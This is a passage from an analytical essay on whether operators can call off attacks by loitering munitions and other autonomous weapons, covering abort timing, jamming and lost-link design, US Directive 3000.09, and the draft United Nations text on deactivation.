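Harop can fly for up to nine hours, but an operator is unlikely to have control for all of that time. *Loitering Munitions* (2017), a guide from the Center for the Study of the Drone in the United States, gave Harop's range as 1,000 kilometres. If that is right, the aircraft can fly about five times as far as its data link reaches without a relay. The operator's attention is also limited. When several Harops are in the air, the operator searches with one and only monitors the others.

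Loitering time is most useful before the dive. An operator who is unsure about a vehicle can watch it for an hour, see who gets in and out, and decide against attacking. A fighter pilot with a fire-and-forget missile has no comparable chance to watch the target. Once the loitering munition starts its dive, however, the time left to stop it is closer to that in the earlier air-defence missile cases.

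Suppose a Harop dives vertically from 3,000 metres at 116 metres a second, the top speed given for Harpy. It hits the ground after 26 seconds. (A real dive would probably be faster, which makes everything below worse for the operator.) To save the munition, the operator has to leave it enough height to pull out:

**height needed = speed² ÷ turning acceleration**

At an acceleration of four times gravity (39 metres per second squared), an invented but reasonable figure, that distance is about 340 metres. The munition covers it in the last 3 seconds, which agrees with SIPRI's statement that operators can abort until a few seconds before impact. The operator in the earlier invented example, who needed 18 seconds to abort a missile, could stop this attack only if the mistake became visible in the first 5 seconds of the dive.

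The curve of the Earth can block the radio link before the operator has time to act. By the radio-range formula used for the BrahMos, a ground antenna on a 20-metre mast loses sight of a munition 200 kilometres away when it sinks below about 1,960 metres, which in this dive happens 17 seconds before impact. A command could get through only in the first 9 seconds of the dive, too short a time for the same operator to stop the attack in response to anything that first appeared after the dive began. At 100 kilometres, the munition drops out of sight at about 400 metres, and the operator loses almost no time to stop the attack.

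Relaying the signal through an aircraft would solve this problem, but that is harder to arrange at sea. According to The Aviationist, the shortage of relays there was one reason the naval Harop needed a different communications system.

As the weapon dives, the operator sees the target area in more detail but has less time to call off the attack. If the camera shows a strip of ground 175 metres wide from 5 kilometres away, and the image is 1,920 pixels across, a person half a metre wide takes up five or six pixels. At the same zoom setting from 500 metres, the person takes up about 55 pixels and is much easier to recognise, but impact is then four seconds away. A careful operator would zoom in earlier, but someone who steps out of a doorway during the dive may still be only a few pixels wide while there is time to call off the attack.

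### What IAI claims and what others have seen

Most of this description comes directly or indirectly from the company that sells the weapons. In both 2025 brochures, the company claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no figures. The Jerusalem Post's *IAI exhibits upgraded HAROP suicide drone for clients* relays IAI's account of test flights in Israel, in which a Harop loitered for several hours until the target was selected. A demonstration for customers is decent evidence that the aircraft can stay in the air and hit something, but weak evidence of how well an operator could recognise a mistake in a war.

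The best-known early combat use of the Harop was in April 2016, when Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. SIPRI, relying on an Azerbaijani defence website, lists six targets that Harops hit, including artillery, air defences, a military runway and a bus full of volunteers, and says an operator was reportedly in the loop. Armenia's defence ministry said the attack on the bus killed seven people. The Center for the Study of the Drone describes Azerbaijani footage that appears to show a Harop over Armenian targets, but calls the video and the reports unconfirmed.

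If an operator did choose the bus, Harop's camera and link may have worked exactly as IAI advertises. A camera can show that a vehicle is a bus, but however long the drone loiters, the operator needs other information to tell whether the people inside are civilians or fighters on their way to the front. None of these accounts mentions an operator calling off a dive, so they do not show how well the abort works.

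There is even less evidence about Harpy. Bode and Watts warn that outsiders cannot verify whether or when armed forces use Harpy or Harop in an autonomous mode. Verification will be even harder with the Mini Harpy, a later IAI product that carries both a radar seeker and a camera. IAI advertises operation by a person or "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". Janes quotes a company statement that operators keep control "up to the last moment". That may be true whenever they have a working link and choose to use it, but an observer on the ground could not tell which option the crew had picked.

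In the 1990s the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began developing LOCAAS, a small loitering munition designed to find mobile missile launchers by itself. The Center for the Study of the Drone reports that the Air Force dropped it because it considered the lack of human oversight too great a risk. SIPRI also lists this among the reasons such programmes were dropped, along with cost and technical problems.

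### What jamming takes away

Jamming means transmitting radio noise that drowns out a signal. The Harop brochure claims immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, the signals from space that an aircraft uses to determine its position. Navigation is separate from the data link, so a Harop that lost its link could still determine its position very accurately, but nobody could tell it to stop.

A jammer near the target has a large advantage over a distant control station. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so with the same antennas, a 1-watt jammer 1 kilometre from the munition can match a 10,000-watt control station 100 kilometres away. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this advantage, but it grows as the munition approaches the target, which is when the operator most needs the link.

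Jamming also affects the two directions of the link differently, because it interferes with the receiver. A jammer beside the target drowns out commands sent to the munition, but the video may still reach the control station, whose receiver is far from the jammer. The operator can then see the whole dive clearly but be unable to abort it. If the jammer is close to the control station instead, the operator may lose the video even though an abort command would still reach the munition.

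### What a munition does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a munition will do if it stops receiving commands.

| After losing the link, the munition | What the operator can still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circles or flies home | Cancel or resume the attack if the link returns | An armed aircraft may run out of fuel, or come down among its own side |
| Destroys itself or ditches | Nothing, but there is no attack | Wreckage falls near wherever the link failed, and a jammer is enough to defeat the weapon |
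| Continues to a target the operator chose | Nothing | It hits the target even if the choice was wrong or civilians have arrived since |
| Searches for a new target | Nothing | It attacks something that no person chose |

Flying home after losing the data link suits small drones that can land. The Aviationist describes Rotem, an IAI quadcopter with an emergency return mode and a warhead that the soldier can remove after it lands. A Harop cannot land, so it could only fly back to some area and circle there while it waits for the link to return.

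If a munition self-destructs when it loses its data link, the operator has to stay connected for the attack to happen. If it continues to its target instead, the operator loses the ability to stop it when the link fails, rather than a few seconds before impact, and the enemy can make that happen sooner by jamming the link. A munition that searches for a new target after losing its link works much like a Harpy, because a person approves the attack at the start but that approval may have no connection to what the munition eventually hits. The United States directive on autonomous weapons distinguishes between continuing to a target and searching for a new one in its rule on degraded communications.

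The same design choice determines what happens if an operator switches off the control station while munitions are in the air. The signal stops, just as it does under jamming, and munitions designed to continue or search without it will go on attacking. An operator who wants to end the attack should send an abort command before switching off the station.

### Switchblade, Spiderweb and the V2U

Three recent weapons show how these choices work in practice, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, discusses all three.

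Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, but operators largely flew them by hand and gave up control only at the final dive. Using software to steer the last part of the flight is called *terminal guidance*. The account is plausible because an executive at the manufacturer, AeroVironment, described a similar division of work in an interview that Bode and Watts quote. The executive said that the operator indicates what to look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft and keeps it on the target. Both accounts describe what the weapon can do, but neither includes measurements of how often it stays on the right target without a link.

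In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. The attack is well documented, but the software's role in it is less clear. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could adjust their path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. A person may therefore have chosen a row of parked aircraft while the software chose which one to hit. The article does not report how many drones lost their links, so people may have steered most of them all the way.

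Russia's V2U is the most worrying of the three, and the claims about it are the least certain. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Russia deployed it in February 2025 as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator and no radio link. Ukraine is well placed to examine drones that crash on its side of the front, but it is at war with Russia and so is not a neutral source. A drone's computer and software can at best show that it is able to select a target. Investigators would need its logs or mission settings to know whether it did so in a particular attack.

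A 2021 United Nations report linked the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, to attacks without a data connection on retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

### Is a drone that guides itself better than one that falls?

Russia and Ukraine have both fitted terminal guidance to some small attack drones because jamming near the front is heavy. Supporters can argue that this makes attacks more precise, because a drone that loses its link a few hundred metres from a tank still hits the tank, when it might otherwise crash into whatever is below.

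Claimed hit rates are a poor guide to the size of the benefit unless it is clear where the count starts. If 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough to lock onto a target and 40 hit it, the hit rate is 80% counted from lock-on or 40% counted from take-off. Just Security gives no hit rates for Switchblade, Spiderweb or the V2U, and no distances at which operators give up control.

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose 100 drones lose their links near the end of their flights, and 5 of them are heading for something they should not hit. Without guidance, 10% reach their targets and the other 90 drones fall nearby. With guidance, 70% reach their targets and 30 fall nearby. Guidance prevents 60 stray crashes, but the number of wrong targets hit rises from an average of 0.5 to 3.5. If every hit on a wrong target harms civilians, guidance reduces the total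 harm only when more than one stray crash in 20 would have done so:

**3 extra wrong hits ÷ 60 fewer strays = 5%**

In a town, strays might well be that dangerous. Over empty fields they almost certainly are not.

This comparison leaves out a drone that disarms or destroys itself when the link fails. Such a drone would almost never hit the wrong target, and its wreckage would be less dangerous than a live warhead. But a good jammer would protect any tank from it, so it would miss nearly all its intended targets. The main advantage of terminal guidance over this design is military. That may be reason enough to use terminal guidance, but an army that chooses it over self-destruction is not doing so to protect civilians.

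If the operator would otherwise have kept control to the end, jamming rather than terminal guidance takes away the last chance to stop the attack. But terminal guidance also lets operators hand over control while the link still works, or send drones into places where they know it will fail. The effect of handing over control depends on how far the drone is from its target. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the last 300 metres in 10 seconds, so an operator who needs 18 seconds to stop an attack could not have stopped it from there anyway. If the same operator hands over control at 2 kilometres, the drone flies for another 67 seconds, and the operator could have corrected a mistake that became visible in the first 49.

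Terminal guidance therefore seems easy to defend when it covers only the last few hundred metres to a target that a person has just looked at. It becomes harder to defend as the distance grows, particularly where people or vehicles are moving around the target. The same argument does not apply to a drone that searches for a new target after losing its link. Better steering helps such a drone hit whatever its software has selected, so if the selection is wrong, the drone might do more harm than if it had fallen.

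## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, and gives much less weight to whether anyone can still stop the attack. A drone that loses its data link falls into one category if it flies on to the target its operator chose and another if it starts looking for a new target, even though no one can recall it in either case.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with a longer edition in January 2023. The directive binds the American armed forces and the officials who develop and buy their weapons, but it is an internal order rather than a law, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the new edition, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense,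 2023). The main definitions had no major changes, but several smaller changes elsewhere affect who can stop a weapon, and from where.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the system has failed. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

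| Category | Who selects the target | Power to stop an attack that the definition requires | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | None after the operator selects the target | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Ending engagements before unacceptable damage | Yes, except for certain defences |
| Other autonomous | The system | None | Yes, except for non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming |

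The semi-autonomous category explicitly includes fire-and-forget missiles, even those that find their target only after launch, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator has selected. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM at a particular radar track should meet that condition, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody can recall it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as autonomous, but its crew can halt an engagement before launch and may be able to abort the missile afterwards. The categories therefore don't rank weapons by human control after launch, which may be greater for the Patriot than for the AMRAAM.

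The directive's scheme makes more sense as a way to decide which weapons need extra scrutiny before the military buys them. If an operator selects the target, at least one person has considered that particular attack, which may not be true if the system selects it.

### Ending an engagement before "unacceptable" damage

The directive comes closest to requiring that someone can stop a weapon in its definition of "operator-supervised" weapons, which includes an operator's power to end engagements. The rules do not require this power, so an autonomous weapon without it is not forbidden, but it does not qualify for the exemption from senior review that covers some supervised defences.

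The glossary doesn't define "engagement" or specify how much damage is unacceptable or how quickly the operator must be able to act. Suppose a Phalanx gun opens fire on a friendly aircraft. The operator can stop the gun after about a second, but by then it is probably too late to save the aircraft. If losing one friendly aircraft is unacceptable damage, Phalanx doesn't meet the definition. If the phrase refers to a faulty system that keeps attacking one wrong target after another, an off switch is usually enough to meet the definition.

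Officials probably use the looser reading, since the Pentagon treats Phalanx as an exempt defence. That reading matches Scharre's idea of the supervisor as a fail-safe who limits the damage. But under it, an official could truthfully say that a weapon's operators can "terminate engagements" even if no operator could have saved the first aircraft.

Other clauses require displays that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". These clauses also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. But deactivating a launcher does not stop a missile it has already fired. Nor does any clause require the display to include evidence independent of the system's own classification, which is what the Patriot crews of 2003 needed most.

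### Time limits and lost links

Every weapon the directive covers must complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 edition limited only the time. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in the commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. Scharre also notes that the standard for testing and training has softened from having to "ensure" that weapons behave this way to having to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

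This rule can stop a weapon when no person can, because the weapon itself carries it out. A loitering munition that has lost its link cannot receive operator input, so it would have to ditch or destroy itself when its time ran out. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander wants a munition to search 10,000 square kilometres for nine hours, the munition complies by staying within those limits. The rule also depends on what the weapon can measure. If a missile hits the wrong aircraft on time and inside the permitted area, its computer detects nothing wrong.

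The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Designers had to make sure that if communications failed, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule still allowed the weapon to continue to a target the operator had chosen before the link failed.

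The 2023 edition omits that rule, though most of its effect seems to survive. Under the old text, a drone that searched for new targets after losing its link fell outside the semi-autonomous exemption and needed senior approval. It still needs that approval if its designers intend it to work that way. But the new edition no longer includes the explicit instruction to plan for a lost link. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

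### Exclusions, exemptions and a waiver

The directive excludes some of the weapons that people control least after release and some of those they control most. It does not apply to mines, which can wait for years and then explode under whatever sets them off, with nobody watching and often no way to switch them off. Separate treaties and policies cover mines, which is a reasonable administrative reason to leave them out. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, which are among the easiest to redirect in flight.

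The directive's most demanding rule for the weapons it covers is the senior review. Three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the forces use it. They check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

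Supervised defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from the senior review if they fire only at "materiel", meaning equipment, and protect bases or vehicles with people in them. Phalanx is one example. These defences must still pass the ordinary testing and legal checks. Scharre lists aircraft among the objects they may target, and an aircraft with a crew inside is still equipment.

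In 2012 the exemption applied only to weapons at crewed bases or on crewed vehicles. Scharre points out that this put people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 edition extends the exemption to networked defences located away from the base or vehicle they protect, and to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For the latter, it does not repeat the condition that the attack be sudden or overwhelming.

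This may be the most important change for anyone who has to stop a weapon. A sailor can cut the power to a malfunctioning gun on the same ship, but a distant supervisor has to send a command over a network. If jamming or a fault breaks the network, that supervisor may be unable to see what the weapon is doing or stop it. The definition of a supervised system still requires a way to intervene during a failure. A careful designer would therefore add a backup link or make the weapon hold fire when it loses contact, but the directive leaves that choice to the designer.

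The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The old edition required three officials to request the waiver together, but any one of four can now request it. The old edition also excluded the legal review from the waiver. The new edition doesn't repeat that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon the directive covers.

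### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin builds for the American military, shows how much a weapon's classification can depend on the phrase "selected by an operator". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, describes a promotional video in which the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies one ship among several and plans its final approach without contact with a person. In December 2013 Gubrud asked Pentagon officials at a robotics contest whether this was an autonomous weapon. They didn't answer, but the New York Times reporter John Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

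The Pentagon does not appear to have published its reasons, but the directive suggests them. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets by itself, as long as an operator decides which targets it attacks. If a crew knows about a particular enemy ship and sends the missile to sink it, the missile is carrying out a human choice when it recognises the ship. Scharre and Horowitz defended the category in similar terms in an exchange with Gubrud. They wanted to keep the word "decision" for what the person does.

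Gubrud replies that the missile makes decisions in every sense that matters to an engineer. It compares radar and infrared signals with its database, calculates how well an unknown ship matches, and attacks if the score is high enough. The designers cannot require complete certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything. In Gubrud's view, the operator has chosen an idea of a ship, and the missile decides which real ship fits it.

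The length of the flight makes Gubrud's point stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile flies 370 kilometres at 250 metres a second, which takes about 25 minutes. A ship moving at 30 knots (15.4 metres a second) could by then be anywhere within about 23 kilometres of where the crew last saw it:

**search area = π × (ship's speed × time since last sighting)² ≈ 1,600 square kilometres**

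If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square kilometres, that circle contains an average of 1.6 of them, and the chance that it contains none is only about 20%. After a flight of one minute, the circle covers less than 3 square kilometres, and the chance of finding another ship in it is about 0.3%. The operator makes the same choice in both cases, but only in the short flight does that choice almost settle which ship the missile can hit. In the long flight, the outcome depends heavily on the software.

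The 2023 edition addresses part of this criticism, Gubrud's complaint that an operator might "select" a target merely by naming a type. The new glossary rules that out by defining a specific target group as something like a particular flotilla or formation of tanks, not a general class or a model of tank or aircraft. A missile that a crew sends against a known flotilla can therefore be semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to sink any cruiser it finds would be autonomous. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the document.

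An inspector could not necessarily tell whether the missile was autonomous or semi-autonomous by examining it, because the difference depends on the orders. The classification may also change during the flight. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander's original choice of target still covers them.

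Gubrud would count any weapon as autonomous once it needs no further human action to complete an engagement. This definition is simpler, but it also covers the AMRAAM missile and the wartime Zaunkönig torpedo, and Scharre and Horowitz objected that it would make the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud accepts that such weapons are autonomous and would list exceptions in a treaty. The treaty would allow defences against incoming munitions, with human supervision, limits on range and a ban on automatic return fire, but it would ban missiles that hunt for targets.

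The Pentagon's classification seems defensible on its own terms if the crew has a recent sighting of a particular ship, and harder to defend as the sighting gets older. But neither side's definition depends on whether a person can stop the weapon, so adding or removing an abort link would not change the missile's category. Gubrud counts a system as autonomous even if a supervisor could override it, and the Pentagon counts one as semi-autonomous even if nobody could override it.

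### Is judgment before launch enough?

American policy does not generally require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though Pentagon officials often claim that it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive, and its drafters left it out on purpose. The directive requires human judgment, by which Horowitz means an informed human decision before the use of force. Horowitz argues that the phrase wrongly implies a kind of continuous oversight that even ordinary guided weapons do not have. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a separate 2022 policy promises a human in the loop for them.

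Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target where radio links don't work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can override it afterwards. Horowitz considers this the same in principle as launching an AMRAAM with a smarter seeker. In a harder case, a commander sends out uncrewed aircraft to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The commander has exercised judgment about the mission and remains responsible for it, although no person selects each bomber.

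This is a convincing account of what the directive requires, and it's more candid than calling these weapons "in the loop". But a smarter seeker also reduces what people need to know before launch. The AMRAAM pilot needs a track on one aircraft, whereas a commander with a good enough seeker can launch after a report that bombers are somewhere in the area. Both exercise judgment before the use of force, but the commander knows much less about the aircraft that gets hit. The directive doesn't specify how much is enough. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that "appropriate levels" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason for flexibility, but the vagueness makes the standard very hard to fail.

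The missile that nobody can overrule is also hard to reconcile with another part of the directive. The 2023 edition requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read literally, this would require a way to stop the missile in flight. Officials could reply that the missile might break off its attack by itself, or that the principle only requires them to be able to stop using a faulty model. But withdrawing the model would not protect anyone in the path of the first missile to malfunction.

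In a January 2026 Army War College monograph, Deveraux argues that the directive covers developing and testing weapons at length but gives little guidance on when commanders may use them. Deveraux proposes training and certifying the people who plan attacks with these weapons, defining what a commander must do before authorising an attack, using a checklist for each mission to restrict targets and situations, and investigating mistakes. Reports would go into a shared database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents. Deveraux also warns against keeping the authority to launch at too high a level.

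Much of this would have helped in the accidents described earlier. A checklist might have caught the missing end-stops at Lohatla, if they were in fact missing, and a shared record of false missile tracks might have reached the Patriot crews in Kuwait. Policymakers are therefore right to pay more attention to what happens before activation.

The trouble is Deveraux's premise that designing a weapon and choosing its mission amount to controlling it. By that standard, the gun at Lohatla was under human control while it killed nine soldiers. A definition of control that no malfunction can violate can't help decide whether a weapon needs an abort. A checklist also records what planners knew at launch, which may be half an hour or several hours out of date during a long flight. Deveraux's framework could address this by adding a restriction that, beyond a certain flight time, the weapon must accept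 a command to break off. Policymakers would then have to consider what operators can do after activation, at least for weapons with long flights.

### The revision of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, the official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and quoted from a new chapter on the future in a report carried by NDTV. The chapter says that a human in the loop currently starts each action, and it predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

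Someone who monitors an attack may have no power to stop it, and the published quotations don't show whether the authors meant "monitoring" to include that power. They warned against relying too much on AI "without human oversight" and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future, but it is harder to reconcile with Phalanx in automatic mode. The official may not have counted a gun computer from 1980 as AI, or may have meant that somebody always decides to switch on the automatic mode. Under the second reading, "in the loop" means what Horowitz calls judgment, but the public will probably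 take it to mean much stronger control.

A similar difference was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that supplied software for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous" and does not require a final human decision for each attack, so Anthropic was asking for more than the directive requires.

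President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new edition should also treat targeting software as a weapon system if it can choose targets and assign drones to attack them. CSIS wants the military to adopt such software faster, but its proposal would also help people stop attacks. When one program directs hundreds of drones, switching it off may prevent new assignments but leave every drone already on its way still flying. A rule that covers only individual drones might not address this.

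New wording will not help much if the people building the weapons don't follow it. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey tested compliance with a 2021 memo, not the directive, and some projects were at an early stage. But the 2023 directive also calls for monitoring after weapons enter service, and there is little reason to expect officials to find that easier.

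The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In early December there was still no public sign of a directive revising the 2023 edition, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials planned to name the command's first permanent commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October.

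## The United Nations draft text on deactivating autonomous weapons

No other country has to follow the Pentagon's directive. The closest thing to an international rule on stopping an attack already under way is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war. Under this article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the attack would probably cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

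Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, considers a similar duty binding on every state under customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory. Both duties are meant to protect civilians, so neither would have covered the Tornado or the Super Hornets, military aircraft that their own side fired on by mistake.

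### Does the duty require a way to stop the weapon?

The rule is easiest to apply to an attack with many shots. Suppose an artillery battery fires six shells a minute at a building, and each shell flies for 30 seconds. An observer then sees nurses carrying patients out. The commander has to order a ceasefire. About three shells are already in the air and will land anyway, but nobody thinks the commander breaks the law by failing to stop them.

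The harder case is a single munition with a long flight that nobody can stop after launch. Lawyers disagree about whether the army has broken the rule or the rule no longer applies.

Supporters of the narrower reading hold that the duty applies only where someone can cancel the attack. They can point out that in 1977 hardly any munition could be recalled, and no state believed it was outlawing shells and unguided bombs. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The rule in the Red Cross's study of customary law requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel, which could also permit weapons that nobody can stop.

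The broader reading starts from the wording of the treaty's Article 57, which repeatedly limits the duties of people planning an attack to what is "feasible" but does not use that word in the clause on cancelling an attack. The article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. And if the duty did not apply to weapons without an abort function, an army could avoid it by buying such weapons.

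The narrower reading seems legally right, because the broader one would make nearly all artillery illegal. But the same article also requires planners to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons. If two munitions would both destroy the target but an army can call off only one of them, it should normally use that one when civilians may well arrive during the flight. What is feasible depends on military circumstances, so heavy jamming or a shortage of munitions that can be called off could justify using the other.

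This still leaves the odd result that the crew with the safer weapon has more ways to break the law. A Harop crew that sees a school bus stop beside its target has to call off the dive. A Harpy crew attacking a radar at the same spot can't see the bus or stop the munition, so the duty to cancel requires nothing of that crew after launch. A separate rule on how weapons must be built could correct this, and two older treaties contain such rules.

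### Mines and torpedoes that disarm themselves

Sea mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 broke loose from their anchors and went on sinking merchant and fishing vessels after the war had ended. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague responded with a convention that set three technical conditions:

- A drifting contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceased to control it.
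- An anchored contact mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose.
- A torpedo had to become harmless once it missed its target.

The diplomats accepted that nobody would control these weapons after release, so they limited how long the weapons could stay dangerous or how far the danger could spread. In a current of 2 knots, a drifting mine could travel about 3.7 kilometres in its permitted hour. Mines that stayed anchored had no fixed deadline, and the states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless after a limited time.

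A torpedo had to disarm only after a miss, so none of this protected a ship that was hit by mistake. Homing torpedoes later made it harder to decide what counted as a miss. If a Zaunkönig passed one ship and turned toward the propeller noise of another, it's not obvious that the torpedo had missed yet.

The 1996 protocol on mines is much more exact. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. It covers, among other things, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. Many states have since given up anti-personnel mines under a separate 1997 treaty, but the 1996 figures remain the best example of a numerical standard for weapons that switch themselves off.

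The protocol distinguishes three mechanisms. *Self-destruction* destroys the munition. *Self-neutralisation* uses a built-in device to make it inoperable. *Self-deactivation* makes it inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. For scattered anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup self-deactivation feature must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

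For 1,000 mines that meet the standard exactly, this means:

| Time after laying | Mines that have not self-destructed | Mines that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 100 | Up to 100 |
| 120 days | 100 | 1 |

The backup therefore has to disarm 99 of the 100 mines that the first mechanism missed:

**permitted backup failures = 0.1% ÷ 10% = 1%**

If 5% of the mines failed to self-destruct, the backup could fail in 2% of those and the mines would still meet the limit of one working mine in 1,000. But the two rates can be combined this way only if the mechanisms fail independently. A manufacturing fault that disabled both in the same 1% of mines would leave ten working mines in 1,000, ten times the limit.

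The 99 disarmed mines also stay in the ground with their explosive inside. People clearing the field can't tell them from the one that still works, so they must treat all 100 as live. The percentages limit how long the danger lasts, but for the first 30 days any of the 1,000 mines may kill anyone who steps on it, including civilians.

Having two mechanisms makes the standard easier to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one mine in 1,000 will fail, an inspector testing complete mines would need about 3,000 successes in a row. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the inspector could test them separately and would need about 30 successes in a row for the first and 300 for the second.

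### The draft of December 2025

Experts discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems ("GGE on LAWS"). Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for the last three years and guided its talks with a "rolling text" that he revised as they went along. The first version listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* is dated 26 November 2024.

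The 18 December 2025 edition of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft lists measures by which states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One is to make sure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms.

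#### What "and/or" permits

A weapon can satisfy this measure if a person can switch it off in time or it can disarm itself, or both. A weapon that no person can stop is therefore acceptable under this measure if it has a suitable mechanism for disarming itself.

| Weapon | How it could meet the measure | What its operators can do about a munition already fired |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The operator holds fire or switches off the gun | Nothing |
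| Patriot | The crew stops the battery from firing | Abort the missile, if there is time |
| Harpy | It destroys itself if it finds no target | Nothing |
| Harop | The operator calls off the attack | Call off the dive until a few seconds before impact |

All four weapons could satisfy the draft text, although only two of them let operators stop a munition after firing it. The draft also counts the mechanism as a way of ensuring human judgement and control. Someone chooses the settings before launch, but a self-destruct timer runs whether or not anyone is watching.

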